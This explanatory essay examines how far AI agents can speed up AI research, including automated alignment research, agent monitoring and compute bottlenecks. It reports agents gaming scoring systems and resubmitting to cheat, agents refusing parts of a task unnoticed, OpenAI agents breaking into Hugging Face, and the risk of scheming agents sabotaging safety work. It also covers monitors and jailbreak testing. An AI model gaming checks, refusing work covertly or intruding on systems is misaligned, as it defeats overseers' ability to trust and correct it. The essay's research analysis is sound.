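Anthropic argues that AI systems' lack of research taste may not hold AI research back much. Ideas like the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is good at this kind of work. Even if people still set the direction, each could steer far more projects than before.

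*AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues that a laboratory can speed up its research by shortening the time between a researcher's idea and its result, even without an agent that does research alone. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) proposes a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks and agents search for promising methods. *Revisiting bottlenecks in automated AI research* reports that its author has not seen models come up with simple, neat ideas like the one behind his shape-evolving program, though he suspects that this may not matter much.

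The mathematical results support part of this view, because they show how far patient work with known ideas can go. OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Mint reports that Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes the work would have been finished by the 1990s "if there had been ten Balabans". On this account, the work needed skilled labour more than a new insight. But Witten sees no comparable groundwork for the second half of the problem, and guesses that a solution is still far off.

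The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues counts against the other claim, that models already do trial and error well. Their agents did badly when something broke and they had to decide what to try next. A trial can fail because the idea is wrong, the code has a bug, or the test was too small, and the agents too often concluded that the idea was wrong. Incremental research therefore also needs judgement, at least when no score shows whether the work is improving. Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of the work at frontier companies is like this, so their result could matter a great deal or fairly little.

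Anthropic also suggests that taste may be another skill that models lack at first and later acquire, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny. The rise from 51% to 64% fits this, though it covers only small decisions and a few months of models. To train taste directly, developers would need a way to score ideas or whole projects. AI reviewers might provide one, since they consistently rejected the agents' papers in the Kirgis experiment. But both papers were bad, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reviewers can tell good papers from bad ones.

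There is no good evidence on whether AI systems can produce rare, important insights. If people have such an idea once every five years, a system that matched them would have about a 10% chance of producing one in a six-month test. These ideas may also be hard to recognise when they first appear. The Transformer relied on attention, which researchers had added to translation programs a few years earlier, and removed many of the components around it. A reviewer in 2017 could reasonably have described it as a new arrangement of known parts.

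### Do agents find only the easy gains?

The opposing view is that setting the direction gives the rest of the work its value. In *Does AI speed up research?*, Iyer calls research taste the main bottleneck and expects agents to find mostly the easy improvements. The essay cites a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR that compares research to picking apples. A robot picks every apple up to a certain height at low cost but cannot reach any higher.

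Suppose an agent can find any improvement to a program that would take an engineer up to a week to find. The first run finds most of these improvements, so a second run adds very little. An engineer who worked for a second week would go on to harder improvements, so two runs of the agent are worth less than two weeks of human work. In March 2026, Cunningham and Shetty estimated that agents could find improvements to the best existing algorithms that would take a person up to about a week to find.

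This account fits much of what agents do in AI research, including how rarely their benchmark solutions use new approaches. It fits the mathematical results less well. Specialists had failed for decades to solve some of those problems, so these were not easy gains. Agents can also find more with each new model, so one model's limits don't apply to its successors. But mathematics may be a special case, because Lean can check each step of a proof, so a model can get further without judging the steps itself.

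Choosing ideas well also matters more when each trial takes more compute. Suppose ten of 100 candidate ideas would work, and a researcher with good taste picks ideas that work 30% of the time, compared with 10% for random picks. If the laboratory has enough compute for only ten trials, the researcher finds three good ideas on average, while random picking finds one. If it has enough to test all 100, it finds all ten regardless of who chooses. Taste therefore matters least for quick experiments on small models, which agents can run by the hundred, and most for deciding which training recipe gets a large share of the cluster.

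## Can safety checks be handed to AI systems?

Safety work at a frontier company includes writing and running tests, searching for failures that no test covers, monitoring agents, research on alignment (making models behave as their developers intend), and judging whether a model is safe enough to use. AI systems already do much of the testing, searching and monitoring. They have also done well at alignment research when people first supplied a way to measure success. Judging whether a model is safe enough is the hardest part to hand over, because nobody can safely find out by trial and error whether the judgement was right.

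### Tests and searches

A safety test usually has a definite result. To measure how often jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) work on a model, an agent can write a thousand of them, send them to the model and have another model grade the answers. Searching for unknown failures works in a similar way. Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released in 2025, puts a model through simulated situations designed to elicit misbehavior over several turns of conversation. If it finds a failure, a person can read the conversation and confirm it.

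A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. If a model misbehaves in one conversation in 10,000, a search needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Agents can run that many, but only in the kinds of situation that somebody thought to include. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from AISI, points out that such searches are less mechanical than they look, because someone, or some model, has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the situation and how to interpret what the tested model did.

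### Watching agents at work

At Anthropic, a monitoring system checks every action by agents on the company's main internal platform before it takes effect, usually within seconds. Mint reports that the system analysed more than a billion decisions in August 2026 and blocked one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. A second system reads the records afterwards. Each week it flags about 100,000 for further automated review and passes about 50 of the most serious cases to people. According to Business Today, one or two in every thousand records are flagged, so people see roughly one record in every one to two million.

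No human team could read that much, so without automated monitoring there would be very little monitoring. But, as with OpenAI's monitoring of training runs, the figures don't show how much the monitors miss. Researchers in a field called AI control try to measure this by testing monitors on models that act as a misbehaving agent, because then they know how many bad actions there were to catch.

People can also fail to notice what agents are doing. Webull reports that agents at Anthropic once refused parts of a task, and nobody noticed until a manual review three days later.

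### An experiment on weak supervisors

People may one day have to supervise models that know much more than they do. Researchers study a small version of this problem, in which a weak model labels the training data for a stronger one. The labels contain mistakes, and the question is how well the strong model can still learn. If *w* is the weak model's own score, *c* is the strong model's score after training on correct labels, and *s* is its score after training with only the weak model's help, the share of the performance gap recovered is

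(s − w) / (c − w)

With a weak score of 60, a ceiling of 80 and a result of 70, the strong model has recovered half the gap.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The weak model had about half a billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion. The models had to tell which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days. They worked 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

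Each of the nine agents had its own isolated workspace but shared findings and code with the others. Wen and colleagues did not prescribe a sequence of steps, because agents had done worse with one in earlier trials. They gave each agent a different, loosely worded direction to explore. Without this, the agents soon settled on a few approaches and made slower progress. One of the better methods estimated how likely each of the weak model's labels was to be wrong, partly by comparing it with the strong model's own answer, and then trained the strong model on corrected labels.

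The two percentages don't compare people and agents on equal terms. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents also had about seven times as many hours, assuming the two researchers worked eight hours a day.

The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which helped them game the score. For example, an agent could change its answer to one test question, see whether the score rose, and so learn the correct answer. The researchers had not foreseen any of the agents' tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. The researchers concluded that anyone using such methods should first test them on completely separate data.

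The researchers' own tests of this kind gave mixed results. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another worked only on mathematics. The researchers then tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they adapted the method poorly, since they tried only one simple way of asking the strong model for its opinion. This one failure is weak evidence against the agents' ideas in general, but the 97% result has so far been shown only on small models.

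Anthropic acknowledges that people chose the problem and decided how to score it. Wen and colleagues expect that kind of work to become the main bottleneck in alignment research, as agents take over proposing and testing ideas.

### An experiment on ten known failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) applied the same approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour that already had public benchmarks. For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up in a short paper and submitted its code to a monitor for approval. It then trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, saw the scores and tried again.

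The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on benchmark questions. Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed, combining three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which lowers the score when results are uneven. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 43%, whereas an ordinary average would give it 63%. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

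| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of the distance covered by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it reads | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group affect what it writes | 60% |
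| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The agents reduced every failure, but some only modestly. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The chosen methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and in nearly all of the Petri audits.

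For comparison, 28 researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. They had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, had each written a paper on at least one of the failures, and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the ability checks and improved the combined score.

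The researchers never saw how their ideas performed, so they could not improve them. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and kept the best. Picking the best of so many noisy scores also inflates the result. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points above the average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They add that researchers at frontier laboratories might have done better.

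The agents' advantage seems to have come from testing and revising their ideas. On the four failures where a human idea scored above zero, the agents took between 2.8 and 14.5 hours to overtake the best human idea, so their early ideas were worse than that one. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference to their final scores, which also suggests that the first idea mattered less than the testing and revising that followed.

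A smaller trial came closer to real practice. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on Petri audits of the ten failures in about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72%, but Anthropic's own training also has to prevent many problems outside these ten. The agent was also working directly to raise the audit score, so its result is less independent than the results on hidden benchmarks.

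Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. A version of Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind the agents, confirmed these cases. The true number could be higher if the reviewer tends to miss the same things as the agents.

### Why the final judgement is harder

Both experiments started with a score, but nobody has an equivalent score for whether a new model is safe. A company can't test this by giving the model a chance to do serious harm, so it relies on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, studies of deliberately flawed models and measurements of a model's inner workings. Bowkis and colleagues argue that someone then has to judge how much can be inferred from each about the model's behaviour in real use, and that people often get such questions wrong without noticing.

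In most sciences, later results expose earlier mistakes. If a company wrongly believes that a training recipe makes its model better at coding, customers soon find out. But a company that mistakes a dangerous model for a safe one may learn of its error only after the model has done harm.

Training can make mistakes harder to see. Suppose an agent's safety research contains 100 errors and reviewers catch 90. The developer then trains the agent to produce work that reviewers approve of, and it stops making 80 of the errors they caught. Reviewers now find only 10 errors, so the work looks far better, but it still contains the 10 they missed before. Agents can also make mistakes that no person would think to check for. In one example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent gives a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own).

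The evidence also has to be combined. Suppose a company initially thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is scheming. It runs ten studies, each of which a harmless model would always pass and a scheming one would pass half the time. If the model passes all ten and the studies are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 1 in 4,000. But suppose all ten depend on the same assumption about how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that it is false, in which case any model would pass. The chance of scheming is then about 1 in 41, a hundred times higher, even though every study was carried out correctly.

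Agents make such shared assumptions more likely because thousands of them may run on the same model. They also produce more studies, which leaves people with more connections to trace. Human experts already find this difficult on a smaller scale. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence its evaluators saw had several plausible interpretations, and that both they and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure about it.

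### When could people trust automated alignment research?

Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), argues that the answer depends on how people can check the work, and he distinguishes three kinds of research. The easiest to check is "number-go-up" work, where people only need to see whether a measurement improved. Both of Anthropic's experiments are close to this. In what he calls normal science, researchers ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts, or whether a mathematical result is correct. Experiments and proofs can't settle conceptual research, so people can only think about whether an argument is right. His main example is philosophy, where he considers humanity's record much weaker.

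Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research is normal science, so he is fairly optimistic about automating it. He would then use the automated researchers to find better ways of checking conceptual work. One way to check research is to examine the work itself, with help from other AI systems if necessary, though Carlsmith doubts this help would let an average online worker judge new research in string theory. The other is to examine the system that produced the work, for instance by testing whether agents that are reliable on easy-to-check problems stay reliable as checking gets harder.

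Scheming would undermine both approaches. A scheming agent could do honest work where people can check it and sabotage the rest, or hold back good ideas. Carlsmith sees three ways forward. The agents may turn out not to scheme, developers may learn to detect or prevent scheming, or people may get useful research out of scheming agents anyway. He calls the last option "quite scary", because it would require very good ways of checking the work itself.

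Even trustworthy agents would need enough time, data and computing power to finish the job before much more capable systems arrived. Carlsmith still thinks there is "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely. Under his plan, people could still review the work as it appears and step in when they see a problem.

The weak point of this plan is the step from problems people can check to problems they can't. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can directly measure whether an agent's reliability carries over, because that would require knowing the right answers to the problems people can't check. They suggest testing it on questions that experts can answer and non-experts can't. If non-experts working with agents regularly reached the experts' conclusions, that would be some evidence that people can supervise work beyond their own ability. It wouldn't show whether they can do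 so when no expert knows the answer.

### Will safety work be automated later than capability work?

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, an online essay, predicts that AI will speed up most research on model capabilities tenfold before it does the same for safety research. Its author rated five areas of each on seven factors, from 1 to 10, with higher numbers meaning AI could speed up the area more easily. The ratings combine the author's opinion with those of three AI models. Capability research averaged 6.45 and safety research 5.21.

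Feedback quality contributed most to capability research's lead, with an average rating of 7.5 against 3.4 for safety research. The ratings for scheming risk and economic incentive differed even more, but the author gave those two factors much less weight. Safety research did better on another factor, because it depends less on computing power and so gains more from additional labour. Doubling that factor's weight would make the two averages almost equal, at about 6.0 and 5.9. The author spent about a week on the forecast and asks readers to treat it lightly.

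The essay's ratings partly support the reply that much safety work is ordinary engineering. Testing for dangerous abilities scored 5.93 and AI control 5.78, both above improving pre-training methods, which scored 5.37. Alignment theory came last with 4.04. Anthropic's experiments also show agents making fast progress on safety problems that come with a score. So safety research probably won't all be automated at the same time. Monitoring and testing may be automated before some capability research, and theory long after most of it.

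Faster testing helps safety research less than it might seem. A company can release a more capable model based on better scores alone, without understanding why it improved. To conclude that the model is safe, the company also needs the judgement that is hardest to automate. Faster testing gives the people who make that judgement more evidence, but they still have to work out what it means.

The order could also change as agents take on longer tasks. A commenter on the essay argues that capability research will slow once it takes weeks to test whether a model is good at week-long tasks, while many alignment experiments will stay short. Chen and colleagues worry, conversely, that the most serious alignment failures may appear only when agents work for days, so safety research would lose the quick feedback their own agents relied on. Both effects seem plausible, and no measurements yet show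 which is larger.

How a company divides its computing power gives some idea of how much it automates safety research. In the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, safety work received about 6% of Anthropic's research compute, but about 12% of the research compute that AI agents directed. The share of compute that agents directed was therefore about twice as high for safety work as for research overall. This is some evidence that safety work at Anthropic is no less automated than its other research. But the total may include very large training runs that people direct, which would lower the agents' share for other research.

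The 6% is also an uncertain guide to how seriously Anthropic takes safety. The figure covers a single week, and Anthropic calls it conservative. Infobae notes that safety research usually needs less compute than training very large models, and that some of it depends more on expertise. A team of fifty people who read and discuss transcripts would add little to the figure.

Outsiders can't yet check such numbers. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job on their chips, with its purpose and the chip-hours it used, and publish totals that auditors can verify. They concede that a company under pressure could exploit loopholes in a simple version of this system, so they also propose stricter audits. Auditors would still have to decide what counts as safety work. For example, training a model not to cheat on coding tasks makes it both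 safer and better at programming.

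## How far do the remaining human tasks and the supply of computing power limit the whole?

AI systems can greatly speed up one part of AI research without speeding up the whole by much. People still choose projects, judge results and decide what to release, and experiments need chips that a company can't get quickly. How much these limits slow research depends on whether people can move to the slow steps and whether more research labour can make up for scarce computing power.

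### Amdahl's law

Say a project takes one unit of time, and AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast. That part now takes *p*/*s*, while the rest still takes 1 − *p*. The speed-up of the whole is the old time divided by the new time:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. If 90% of the work goes ten times as fast, the project takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of the original time, so it is 5.3 times as fast. Even if that 90% took no time, the project would be only ten times as fast, because the remaining tenth would still take as long as before.

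| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Ten times as fast | 100 times as fast | No time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a value for *p*. Anthropic's figure of more than 90% of work at level 3 or above is not a substitute, because people still spend time closely directing level-3 work.

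### What the law leaves out

Amdahl's law applies when the slow part stays as slow as before, but a company can speed that part up by moving people to it. Suppose nine engineers spend nine weeks coding a project, then one research lead spends a week deciding what to do with the results. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 1.9 weeks instead of ten, which is 5.3 times as fast. If two of the engineers then join the lead, and three people decide three times as fast as one, the coding takes about 1.2 weeks and the decision a third of a week, so the project is 6.7 times as fast. If the coding took no time, all ten people could work on the decision, and on the same assumption the speed-up would be 100, compared with 10 if the lead decided alone.

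Moving more people onto the remaining human tasks helps with work that they can divide, such as checking a thousand training examples. It helps much less with a single judgement, which ten people may well take longer to make than one.

The share of work that only people can do also shrinks as AI improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this effect in a model of AI research, where better technology lets each unit of computing power do more research and leaves fewer tasks that need a person. If each doubling of the technology halved the human-only share, a share of 10% would fall to 5% and then to 2.5%, and the maximum speed-up would rise from 10 times to 20 and then 40. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so it covers only the limit set by human tasks.

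A company can also skip some of the slow work. In the first example, if it dropped half of the tenth of the work left to humans, the project would go 7.1 times as fast instead of 5.3. The software company that doubled its output of pull requests did something similar when it let more changes through without human review. But AI can also add human work. Anthropic's staff came up with more projects than the company could pursue, so someone had to choose among them. If the human work in the first example grew by half, the speed-up would fall from 5.3 to 4.2.

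### Bottlenecks in research generally

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, works out what AI could do for research in any field if a laboratory always spends its budget optimally. In his main example, tasks combine as they do in Amdahl's law, and a third of the budget goes to machines and other non-labour costs. If the machines become infinitely productive, progress becomes only 2.25 times as fast.

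By Amdahl's law alone, removing a third of the work makes research 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory also saves a third of its budget, and spending that money on the remaining tasks gives another factor of 1.5, for a total of 2.25. If AI can do only half of the machine tasks, because the rest need things like microscopes, buildings and electricity, progress becomes 1.44 times as fast.

The possible speed-up rises steeply as AI takes over more human tasks. Jones calculates that when machines already do half of all tasks, an infinitely productive AI that takes over a quarter of the human ones can make progress at most four times as fast. If it takes over 90% of them, progress can be at most 225 times as fast.

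| Share of today's human research tasks that AI takes over | How much more productive machines must become |
|---|---|
| About 50% | Without limit |
| 60% | About 100 times |
| 80% | About 10 times |

By this calculation, a company that wants to speed up its research should care more about giving agents additional kinds of work than about making them even better at coding.

The results depend on how strongly tasks hold each other back. For his main value, Jones uses the estimate for the median field in an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. That study looked at differences between the people on a team, not between machines, so it is indirect evidence about AI. Jones also gives an example from his own field, economics. A computer takes a minute to run a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economists' progress in understanding the economy hasn't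 sped up by anything close to that factor.

AI research may gain more from automation than the median field. Jones expects very large gains where nearly all the work is thinking, as in pure mathematics or software design, and modest gains where experiments dominate, as in particle physics. Frontier AI research involves a lot of both thinking and experiments. Its experiments run on computers, which makes them easier to automate than experiments on a particle accelerator, but they still take time and chips.

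### Work that can't be done in parallel

Most economic models of automated research assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. In the Epoch AI report *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this can't hold without limit. He gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

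He therefore adds a ceiling to the usual model. Useful research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the effort that a laboratory can divide up, coordinate and put back together. For example, a company that has a million agents but can coordinate only ten thousand gets the work of ten thousand.

The ceiling exists partly because many steps in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but they may not shorten any single experiment. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more. If each run had to build on the one before, the laboratory could finish at most four a year, however many agents it had. It could partly avoid this limit by improving one model repeatedly in post-training, or by finding ways to reach the same ability with less training. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct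 evidence on how much slow processes like these would slow progress overall.

The other reason is coordination, since a million researchers are useful only if they pursue different plans and learn from each other. The nine agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment soon settled on a few approaches when they weren't each given their own direction. Trammell regards this sameness as a severe limitation today, since copies of one model share their biases. But he expects agents to be much easier to coordinate than people in other ways, because a new copy needs no training period and agents can share code and experiment logs immediately. Developers may eventually be able to make agents more varied than any human team.

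The long-run outcome depends on how fast coordination improves. If it keeps pace with the number of agents, the ceiling never limits progress. If it falls behind the number of agents but still improves faster than the technology as a whole, progress accelerates, but later than the usual models predict. If it improves more slowly than the technology as a whole, automation could permanently speed up progress without making it keep accelerating.

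Trammell has no estimate of where the limit is, and he thinks that in the past a shortage of researchers usually mattered more. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same task, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for the same length of time, to see when additional agents mostly repeat each other's work. Until someone does this, his argument gives reason to distrust forecasts that multiply the number of agents by a constant, but it doesn't show that companies are near the limit.

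### How well can labour replace computing power?

Amdahl's law treats every step as indispensable. In practice, a laboratory can sometimes use more of one input to save another. A researcher who thinks longer about an experiment may need to run it once instead of five times. The elasticity of substitution, which came up earlier for code and human effort, measures how easily this works. With equal weights, research output *Y* depends on computing power *K* and research labour *L* as follows:

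Y = (½Kʳ + ½Lʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity. At σ = 1 the formula doesn't work directly, and output is the square root of *K* × *L* instead. If *K* and *L* both start at 1, so does *Y*. The table shows how output changes when labour grows and computing power doesn't.

| Research labour | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 1 | Output at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
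| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, also the value in Jones's main example, output can never more than double. Economists call inputs complements when the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. If they are substitutes, enough AI researchers could raise output to any level on the same chips.

Equal weights may overstate labour's share. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. If labour has a weight of one third, ten times as much labour gives only 1.4 times the output when the elasticity is 0.5, and 3.0 times the output when it is 2.

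### Two answers from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity for frontier AI research. They collected figures on staff, wages, chip prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, giving 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. If wages rise relative to the price of compute and companies respond by using much more compute per employee, compute and staff are good substitutes.

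When they measured research compute as raw calculating power, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute was 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. The elasticity was −0.10 when they instead measured compute as the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is too close to zero to be distinguished from it. An elasticity of zero would mean that additional researchers achieve nothing unless the number of large experiments also grows.

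The same history could mean that compute and employees can replace each other or that they can't, depending on how compute is measured. Raw compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee. If raw compute is the right measure, they behaved as companies do when one input can replace the other. But the largest models also grew, so the price of an experiment of nearly that size rose faster than wages. If the right measure is the number of those experiments, companies spent a growing share of their money on the input that had become more expensive, as they do when they can't manage without it.

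The disagreement is therefore about whether experiments have to grow with the models, and these data can't settle it. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. An error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed, both estimates could be wrong. The estimate for large experiments could be badly wrong, because a fixed ratio keeps the number of such experiments constant in the data.

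The ratio is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. The two figures may define research differently.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different choices, such as using only DeepMind, where the wage data are best. The experiment version always came out near or below zero. The raw-compute version usually came out well above 1, but it fell to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. So even if raw compute is the right measure, the finding that labour and compute are substitutes is less secure than the figure of 2.58 suggests.

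### From faster people to faster progress

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and developers tend to overestimate such gains. It still finds the overall picture plausible.

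*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by the AI safety group Redwood Research, disputes the number. It gives a low-confidence guess of about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. The guess is how many times faster the staff would have to work without AI for the company to benefit as much. The post adds that well-informed Anthropic employees probably believe the figure is closer to 1.5 than to 4. Neither number comes from a controlled comparison.

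Even if researchers really became four times as productive, progress would not be four times as fast. In the formula with equal weights and fixed compute, output would be 1.6 times as high at an elasticity of 0.5 and 2.25 times as high at 2. If the gain is only 1.55-fold, as Redwood Research guesses, output rises by 20 to 30% at either elasticity, so the elasticity makes little difference yet.

Anthropic's assessment of its progress is much more modest than the poll. Its safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration due to AI, which Redwood Research describes as a doubling of the pace. In July 2026, Anthropic concluded that its new model, Claude Opus 5, did not cross that threshold and was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers. This is consistent with the poll if limits on compute and human decision-making offset much of the gain. METR later found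 that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. That is close to a doubling, but additional chips and staff could account for part of it.

A company can come close to such a threshold long before it automates everything. By Amdahl's law, a project goes twice as fast once AI makes 56% of the work ten times as fast. In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that automated research posed little risk of catastrophe with the models it had at the time. METR objects in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that this argument overlooks the chance that research could accelerate substantially before full automation, which could also contribute to the risk. The review covers Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, not Mythos Preview, so it doesn't assess the situation that the March poll describes.

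### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

Faster progress produces better models, which can speed up the next round of research. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would keep accelerating progress without more staff or chips. They measure models' ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score.

If researchers double the efficiency of their algorithms, a model needs half as much compute to reach the same ability. Models trained with the old amount of compute then gain about 4.5 points on the index, according to the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues use. But algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which suggests that finding the next doubling just as quickly takes twice the effort. To keep up the pace, the better models therefore have to double the company's research effort, so each of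 the 4.5 points has to add about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point actually raises productivity by no more than about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when no study had clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. If staff later became four times as productive, each point added about 9%, since 1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4. A gain of 15% a point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Redwood Research's guess that they became 1.55 times as productive would mean only about 3% a point.

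The paper concludes that the loop isn't strong enough yet to sustain itself. The 9% figure is probably too high, both because people overestimate their gains and because labour is only part of research effort. But the 15% threshold could also be too high. The paper also gives an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. With everything else the same, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% figure.

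An average over 16 points also doesn't show whether the gain per point has risen recently. If the fourfold gain had come entirely with the last eight points, each of those would have added 19%. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to grow, and don't rule out that it will soon pass the threshold.

Passing that point might speed up progress only briefly. Agents improve some parts of training much more than others, and the parts they improve least then limit the total speedup, as Amdahl's law describes. Some parts also have a fixed limit. If chip code already runs at half its highest possible speed, agents can at most double its speed. Other algorithms have improved by factors of ten or more and may still have much room to improve.

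### What OpenAI did with its freed chips

OpenAI's restrictions on its Astra model in August 2026 give a rare view of how a company uses computing power when part of its work stops. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) justifies tighter safeguards by citing Astra's possible cyberattack abilities and an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

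In the week after the 7 August restrictions described at the start, Astra-class models lost more than half their chips while other models gained some. OpenAI calculates that the gain offset about 85% of the loss. Its percentages imply that other models initially had nearly three times as many chips as Astra, so total use fell by only about 2%. Researchers also told the company that they had found other uses for the chips.

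This suggests that teams had experiments waiting for computing power, but it doesn't show how useful those experiments were. Once a company has paid for its chips, running a mediocre experiment costs little more than leaving them idle, so the chips would probably be fully used whether or not the experiments were useful. The figures cover one week and only the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed.

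Besides computing power, engineering and security work held the research back that summer, after the July shutdown of the service in which agents run during training (described earlier) and until teams had adapted.

### Does computing power already limit research?

If the Epoch AI estimate of OpenAI's spending is right, experiments take up most of the computing power in research and development, so a company needs more chips to run more of them. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in 2026 than before, but the company notes that its computing power had also grown significantly, so the added chips may explain as much of the rise as agents do.

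Agents also compete with experiments for hardware. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of research compute used to run its internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If a company moves a fifth of its experimental chips to running agents and gets ten times the research labour in return, then at an elasticity of 0.5 its output rises to 1.5 times the previous level. Output would reach 1.8 times that level if the agents needed no chips.

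Some improvements help only at large scale. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pre-training algorithms became 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models, but only 1.5 times for small ones. If that pattern continues, a laboratory with very capable agents and no new chips would find ideas that it couldn't fully use.

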